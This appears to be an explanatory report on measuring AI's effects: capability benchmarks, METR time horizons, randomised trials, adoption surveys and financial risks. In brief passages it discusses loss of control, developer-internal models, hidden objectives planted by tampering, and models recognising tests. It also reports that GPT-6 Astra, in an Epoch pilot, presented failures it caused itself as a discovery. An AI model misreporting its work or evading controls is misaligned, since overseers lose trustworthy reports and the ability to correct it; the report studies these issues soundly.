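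The effect of chatbots on voters also depends on what people would have read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search results on false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Without a similar comparison for voting rules, we can't tell whether chatbots leave voters worse informed overall.

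Greater AI capability can make deliberate misinformation more persuasive. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI and by 9 after they talked to another person. Outside the laboratory, however, getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. For now, it is therefore more useful to measure how many people misinformation reaches than how persuasively it is written.

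### Debts that depend on future revenue

In October 2026 two International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials, Vamvakidis and Wu, named an AI-driven market correction as one of three growing risks to the financial system (*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, 2026). They are especially concerned about circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that promises to buy its chips. If the developer gets into difficulty, the chip maker loses both expected sales and some of the value of its investment, which makes its own debts riskier. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

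The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, also warns that AI financing is increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and more likely to spread trouble from one part of the financial system to another. The Bank estimates that the largest data centre operators will issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

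These commitments become dangerous when revenue falls short of expectations. Suppose a company borrows on the expectation that AI will earn it $100 billion, and needs $80 billion to meet its payments. If it earns $60 billion, it is $20 billion short, even though it has many paying customers and its models may be excellent. Trouble could also start outside the industry. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher government bond yields could depress the value of AI-related assets.

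Capability can also threaten banks through cyberattacks, which the Bank of England treats separately. More sophisticated agents, and models that anyone can download, are making these attacks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Regulators might describe both this threat and the risk from borrowing as "AI and financial stability", but they need different evidence for each. To assess borrowing, they should look at balance sheets and contracts, while to assess attacks they need to know what the models can do and how well banks defend themselves.

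### How strong the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and on research published before December 2025. They don't score every danger on a common scale, but for each one they set out what researchers have established and what is missing. (Financial instability has no chapter in their review, which concentrates on dangers at the frontier of AI capabilities.)

| Danger | What researchers have established | Main gap |
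|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes | Many well-documented cases | Few statistics on how common or severe they are |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI often persuades at least as well as non-experts | Little systematic evidence that it is widespread or effective elsewhere |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall |
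| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How far the need for materials and laboratory skill still stops people |
| Loss of control | Early signs of the relevant abilities, below the level required | Experts disagree about whether it is plausible at all |

The judgments closest to formal grades concern cybercrime. AI is judged "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it is clearly capable of both and several sources report that criminals use it this way. Its contribution to the theft of data and passwords is judged to be limited and probably secondary to other causes.

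The cyber assessment has become outdated fastest. When the review appeared in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack carried out entirely by AI, although one developer had described an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox, one of the review's core writers, points out that the 2025 edition discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition could cite real incidents. He thinks Mythos Preview has reached another level again.

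Dangers that depend on adoption leave a record of cases as people use the systems. Loss of control has no such record, so the evidence consists of laboratory studies, models and theory. The lack of cases is a reason for uncertainty but only weak evidence that the danger is small, because there would be no cases either way until systems became capable enough. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean choosing ineffective measures and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

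### Can a model be dangerous before it is a product?

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than while it is being developed. Their best argument for this is that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A model that improves its own design doesn't gain permission to run a power station, or customers who trust it, by doing so. The path from a capability to its effects on society is long, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard.

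Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, remarks in *Bubble Politics* that focusing on products hides some of the largest risks, such as those from the use of models inside the major laboratories. The essay doesn't develop the point, but the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues give for loss of control support it. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities in that way, and people must give it the access and opportunity to do harm. None of these conditions requires the system to have customers, since a developer can run its strongest model on its own code and computers months before release, and that model may help to build the next one.

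Bengio and colleagues also discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective. The harm might come only after release, but the tampering would happen during development, where customers and regulators can't see it. Nobody has shown that this is feasible in practice with a highly capable system, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

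Part of the disagreement comes from the word "deployed". If it includes use inside the laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is compatible with Leicht's but less reassuring, because only the company's own staff and security systems could intervene. If it means released to the public, the claim doesn't cover the cases that worry Leicht, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that a model can't do serious harm from inside a company. Their argument about outside limits works well for job losses, where thousands of employers have to act. It is weaker for a model that already has access to valuable computers, where they have to rely mainly on the claim that control is easy.

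Outside investigators could test that claim by letting strong models try to get past a developer's controls and counting how often the controls fail. Companies could also publish how often their own agents exceed their permissions and how long it takes someone to notice. The results would support Narayanan and Kapoor if failures were rare and staff caught them within minutes, even as the models improved, and would support Leicht if failures were frequent and went unnoticed for weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so records of real work would be better evidence than staged trials.

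A second test is whether progress still has to wait for chips and slow experiments after AI takes over much of a laboratory's research. If it does, these outside limits are real, but if progress speeds up sharply with the same chips, they are weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Narayanan and Kapoor are planning an early warning system for when AI agents cross the capability thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They accept that crossing those thresholds would put their views about non-technical barriers under much more strain.

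Sales and user numbers can't settle the dispute, because a model could be dangerous inside a laboratory whether or not its successor sells. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, since Narayanan and Kapoor would expect none, and most people on Leicht's side would expect none until models are considerably stronger. Near misses would be better evidence, but the companies hold most of the records.

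## Capability tests and controlled trials

Public evidence about what AI can do comes mostly from benchmarks, time horizons and randomised trials. A benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a model completes. A time horizon is calculated from such results. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model starts to fail more often than not. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people get AI and then compare how well the groups do.

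Benchmarks and time horizons leave out the people who would use the model, and usually any work that a computer can't mark. Controlled trials include those people, but take months to run and analyse, so the results often concern models that the companies have already replaced. The results also may not hold for other users or tasks.

How much a test's omissions matter depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The bar exam works better as a test of human candidates than of models, because a person who passes can usually do things the exam leaves out, such as remembering what a client wanted last week. A model may pass without being able to do those things, so the same score is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

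### Why a pass is more informative than a failure

A test result is usually a lower bound on capability, because a model can fail at a task it is able to do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the preparation a fair test needs. Its staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on every task and check whether the limit on how much text it could use was high enough. With a worse scaffold or a lower limit, the same model would score lower.

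A pass is harder to explain away, but the model may have seen the answers in training or found a way to score points without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for the second problem by hand. If neither happened, a model that passes can do the task.

A capability test result gives a lower bound on capability at the tested tasks, but doesn't establish how useful a system is at work. In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks meant to track economic value. It expected progress on them to go along with usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. Code can also pass every automatic check and still be unacceptable to colleagues. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when a program checks it.

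### Time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

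When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 3 hours and a 20% chance for tasks that take 48 hours. The 80% horizon, which can be several times shorter than the 50% horizon, is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, though people often read it that way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

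The horizons grew quickly in 2026. At the start of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report of the main result, which is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

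These numbers are much less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that only 31 of the 228 tasks in use at the time took people eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the statistical model in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), acknowledges that models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

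Construct validity is also a concern, because human time is a proxy for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters when extrapolating the trend, because equal steps on the graph have not always represented equal progress.

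METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the project, so it compares AI with a new contractor rather than an experienced employee. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs, unlike these tasks, involve other people and have no clear criterion of success that a program could check.

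The November update covered some of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

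Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on work inside the two companies. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best models in September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, so the size of the gap depends on Naam's extrapolation. Naam also discusses the objections that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead. Even so, an error in the extrapolation is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The gap would make the charts a bad guide to everyday research work, though they could still be right about the tasks that METR tested.

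### Trials with developers and novices

For its best-known trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that the programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who had little to learn about their own code, so it is now mainly of historical interest, although people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. The more lasting result is that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

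METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a longer replication, which became unexpectedly difficult because many programmers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from it, so a trial without them is likely to underestimate the benefit. Adoption can thus make capability harder to measure, because it removes the people researchers would compare with users. METR has tried to get around this by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with a coding agent, which can give an upper limit on the time saved.

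METR's newest method gives every participant AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

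This compares two models, so the benefit over working without AI could be much larger. But research as a whole speeds up by a factor of less than 1.8 if the new model helps with only some tasks. Suppose tasks like this one take up 40% of a researcher's time and the new model doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/1.8, or about 82 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.2 times as fast. Newsroom America reports that a separate METR study earlier in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People want an overall figure like this, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

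The largest public trial on dangerous uses concerns biology. Language models' high scores on tests of biological knowledge have led to fears that they could help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including using a pipette and growing cells. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

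The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

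Other measures in the trial look somewhat better for AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight. The data suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners a little but did not make them competent virologists.

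Part of the reason is that participants had trouble getting correct answers. The models gave usable instructions for tasks that follow a standard procedure, but they often recommended the wrong materials for one that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The people with AI came to think less of it over the eight weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

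A skilled user could have got more out of the same models, and the models have improved a great deal since. The trial is therefore good evidence about beginners in 2025 but weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### AI against doctors and against an employer's standard

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a Microsoft diagnostic study, published in Science the same month, that seems to point the other way. An AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

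The second comparison, on typical cases, is probably more useful, because medical journals tend to publish unusual cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. The system's lead falls from 47 percentage points to 33 on the typical cases, which is still very large. This is strong evidence that AI can reason its way to a diagnosis when the information it needs is available on request. It is weaker evidence about patients' health, because the study treated no patients and did not compare doctors with and without the system. In practice, a patient may forget to mention a symptom, or a doctor may overrule good advice.

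Epoch AI set a different standard by asking whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own employees. Its staff grade the models' output by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that such a task has failed and is not 65% done, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones and somebody has to find and correct every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

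*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

The finding that no model passed is a little less striking because Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them. For example, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. A set of tasks that excludes the solved ones will always make AI look unready, however many other tasks it can already do.

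### Why the results seem to clash

Someone could cite these studies as evidence that AI beats experts, slows them down, or makes no difference. The table lists what each study compared.

| Study | AI tested | Who did the work | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trial | Tools of early 2025 | Experienced programmers | Time taken, with AI and without | 19% slower with AI |
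| Biology trial | Models of mid-2025 | Beginners | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Microsoft | MAI-DxO | AI alone | Correct diagnosis, against physicians | 83% against 36% on very hard cases |
| Epoch AI, November | Six models of 2026 | AI alone | Everything an employee must get right | No task passed |
| METR's pilot | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | People with AI | Time to reach the same result | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

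These results do not contradict each other. More than a year separates the first two from the rest, which is a long time at the present rate of progress. The tasks also differ. A diagnosis is a short answer that an examiner can mark right or wrong, while keeping cells alive for weeks takes manual skill as well as knowledge.

Changing only the standard for success can reverse a test's result. Microsoft's system did far better than the physicians, yet it was wrong in 17% of the very hard cases. If the study had required a correct diagnosis every time, as an employer might, both the system and the physicians would have failed. If Epoch AI had asked only whether a model did better than an untrained person, several of the failures it recorded might have counted as successes. "AI outperforms doctors" compares AI with people, while "AI can't do an analyst's job" compares it with a fixed requirement,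 so both claims can be true.

### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfect capability test wouldn't be enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs. In November 2025, CNBC ran the headline *MIT study finds AI can already replace 11.7% of U.S. workforce*. The study, *The Iceberg Index* (2025), had estimated that 11.7% of American wages go to skills AI systems could technically perform, but the headline presented this figure as a share of workers. *The Iceberg Index* states that its index measures exposure to AI and does not predict job losses.

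That step needs several premises. Suppose AI can do tasks that fill 12% of the working time in some occupation. Employment falls by 12% only if every premise in the left-hand column below is true. The right-hand column uses made-up numbers to show what happens as one premise after another holds only in part.

| Premise | If it holds only in part | Fall in employment so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the tasks as well at work as in tests | It does so for two-thirds of them | 8% |
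| Nobody has to check or correct the results | Checking takes a quarter of the time saved | 6% |
| Every employer uses AI for these tasks | Half of them do | 3% |
| The amount of work people want done stays the same | Lower prices raise it by 1% | 2% |

The calculation also assumes that employers can turn saved minutes into fewer employees. An office of five that saves 6% of its time has saved only 30% of one person's time, and will probably keep all five. Job losses could also exceed the share of tasks that AI can do. If customers start using AI directly instead of paying for a translation, the translator loses the whole job, including the parts that AI does badly. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of jobs that will be lost.

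Radiology is the standard warning against inferring job losses from AI capability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". The first statement is about capability and the second is about jobs. Narayanan points out that radiology is still projected to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified something that radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, the arithmetic above is incomplete even when all its premises are true. But radiology is a single, heavily regulated profession, so its growth doesn't show that copywriters' jobs are safe.

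Hong, Burnham and Bye offer a reason why the effects might arrive suddenly. An employer gains little from a model that meets 65% of the requirements, since somebody still has to check and repair the work, but can hand over the whole task once a model meets all of them. If so, small effects today could be followed by large ones soon after the next few releases. Their own example shows the limits of this argument, since Epoch AI now partly automates its simple charts but its staff still do the other tasks in the test.

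## Surveys and usage records

Capability tests don't measure whether anyone uses the systems, so researchers survey firms or workers, or analyse the logs that AI companies keep of conversations with their models.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the previous two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% said yes, and the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they did so daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The share of American employees who use AI at work is therefore about a half if using it a few times a year counts, but about a sixth if only daily use does.

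### Firms, workers and workplaces

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares four very different figures from three surveys at the end of 2025.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
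| Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. If nine firms have 10 employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 910 employees, 300 of whom use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. Allen notes a similar imbalance in the United States, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and these firms use AI the most.

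Allen thinks that firm size explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) made the same adjustment to the Census Bureau's own data. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must have other causes. Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. About a tenth of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey don't know whether their firm uses AI.

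Workers can also be wrong about whether they use AI. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that specialised software may contain AI without its users realising. Employees may use a chatbot without telling their employer, so a firm can honestly report that it doesn't use AI even if half its staff would say they do.

### A survey question that changed twice

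From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and by autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounts and drafting emails. The share immediately rose to 17%, and hardly any of that rise can have come from new use.

The change affected some industries much more than others, so no single correction factor can join the old series to the new one. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

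Even the Census Bureau's new, broader question may miss many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed used European surveys, which ask firms about eight specific AI technologies, to estimate what share of American firms use AI for any purpose. Its estimate for early 2025 was 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found with the new question later that year. Part of the gap may be due to firms that recognise a technology on a list but don't think of it when asked about AI in general.

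The second change was to the survey's wording. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. The new name seems to have made little difference. The last survey under the old name found 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the latest figure, which probably comes from the new wording, is 25.0%.

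The name makes equivocation easy, however. A quarter of American businesses now officially use "superintelligence", most of them to write emails, but the word usually means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

The wording of the survey question did not change between November 2025 and early October 2026, so the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% over that period is the best evidence of real growth. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's chart shows use rising from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. A year earlier, a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large firms giving up on AI, because their rate of use slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer of 2025. That dip was weak evidence that AI had failed, since it rested on two months of data and the question at the time left out most office use.

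### How deeply people use it

In Gallup's surveys, daily use of AI at work has grown proportionally faster than overall use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that a year earlier, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Over the year, the first share grew by about a sixth, to 53%, and the second by more than half, to 16%. The overall figure understates this change because it counts someone who uses AI a few times a year the same as someone who uses it every day.

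Most AI use is still light, and the benefits are concentrated. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of American workers from the summer of 2026. More than half used AI less than once a month. The 9% who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

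*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises extra questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 64% had changed nothing about their business to use it, and about 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Among firms using generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and emails as a main use, and 13% named coding.

It is therefore unsurprising that few firms see large results. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than before. This is a financial figure about AI's customers, and it is crude because it counts a 0.1% gain the same as a 20% gain. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three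 years. The two surveys cover different companies, but the contrast suggests that some of McKinsey's respondents are reporting an effect too small to show up in other measures. Few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure about AI in business comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that works on networks of AI agents. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

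The 95% refers to AI tools built or bought for a particular task, such as processing insurance claims. According to the paper, 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. If these are all shares of the same organisations, most of the 95% had never run a pilot, and the failure rate among organisations that had run one was 75%.

The definition of success was also demanding. Users or executives had to say that the tool had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. A tool still on trial, or one that saved time nobody had measured, did not count. The researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations, it amounts to two or three of them.

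General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better in the same paper. Half of the organisations had tried them out in a pilot and 40% had deployed them. Employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without official approval. Since the specialised tools mostly ran on the same models as the chatbots, weak models can't be the whole reason why one succeeded eight times as often as the other. (The standard of success was probably lower for chatbots, which makes the comparison less exact.)

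Challapally and colleagues blamed tools that didn't retain feedback, adapt to their surroundings or fit into the way people worked. A lack of memory limits capability, so the paper contains some evidence that the AI products of early 2025 learned poorly on the job. That is a much narrower claim than that AI doesn't work. The group had some stake in this explanation, because it was developing infrastructure for agents meant to overcome the problem.

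The paper's summary said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", although an organisation that has measured no return may still have one. Then in August 2025 Fortune ran the headline *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, which treated the lack of a measured return as failure. Technology shares fell in the same week, and some commentators blamed the paper. After that, people could cite "MIT" as having proved that the technology did not work, but the researchers had counted how many organisations could point to a clear gain from one kind of product within months.

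### What providers' logs record

Logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people did rather than what they remember or want to admit. Anthropic publishes summaries of its own logs. For the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) had a model sort a million conversations with Claude by task, using O\*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations. The share in which users handed over a complete task, with little back and forth, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of uses fell into the index's broader category of automation, compared with about half on the Claude website.

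The index reports shares of conversations, which are easy to mistake for amounts. Business and financial tasks fell from 6% of Claude conversations to 3%, but if the total number of conversations doubled over the same period, the number involving those tasks stayed the same. The index also covers only one company's products, and it doesn't record whether an answer was correct or whether anyone used it.

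Appel and colleagues suggest that delegation may have risen because the models improved, because users learned to delegate, or because different people had joined. They also found that, after adjusting for differences in tasks, people in countries with low use per head were more likely to hand over complete tasks than people in countries with high use. Claude was the same in all of these countries, so willingness to delegate depends on more than the model.

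### Nine occupations

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tried to measure capability and use on the same list of tasks. To measure use, they matched about 790,000 work-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to O\*NET tasks. Use was spread widely across occupations, but only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use for at least three-quarters of their tasks. An earlier Anthropic study had put that figure at about 4%.

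To measure capability, the researchers chose nine occupations that appeared often in the conversations and generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios. In each scenario, an agent based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had to complete several steps with software tools. It usually followed the right overall plan, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5, but it carried out only about 60% of the necessary tool calls correctly. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the plan but made more mistakes in the details.

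Somerstep and colleagues conclude that capability is ahead of adoption. They compared the share of scenarios in which the agent followed the plan perfectly with the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the conversations. The gap between the two is hard to interpret for several reasons:

- Many of the conversations were with much older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so part of the gap is simply the progress between those models and Kimi K2.5.
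- The threshold of four conversations depends on the size of the collection. With ten times as many conversations, more tasks would pass it even if nobody's habits had changed.
- An agent can follow a plan perfectly and still enter the wrong figures, so the capability score may be too high.
- Kimi K2.5 also wrote the scenarios and played the parts of the tools and the user, which may have made the test easier or less realistic.

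The conclusion may well be right, but this comparison doesn't establish how large the gap is. A better comparison would use conversations with the same model that was tested and check the finished work as an employer would.

### From low use to low capability

The country data are the clearest evidence that low use of AI doesn't imply weak capability. Relative to its working-age population, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria (4.6 times its expected share, compared with 0.2 times). The model was the same in both countries, so the difference must have other causes, which could include income, internet access and the kinds of jobs people do.

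Past technologies also often spread slowly. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. About 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work in 1984, and the share only reached 50% in 1997. Goldschlag also lists industrial robots, which 12% of American manufacturing establishments used in 2021, sixty years after the first installation. But robots probably spread slowly in part because they could do only a few things well.

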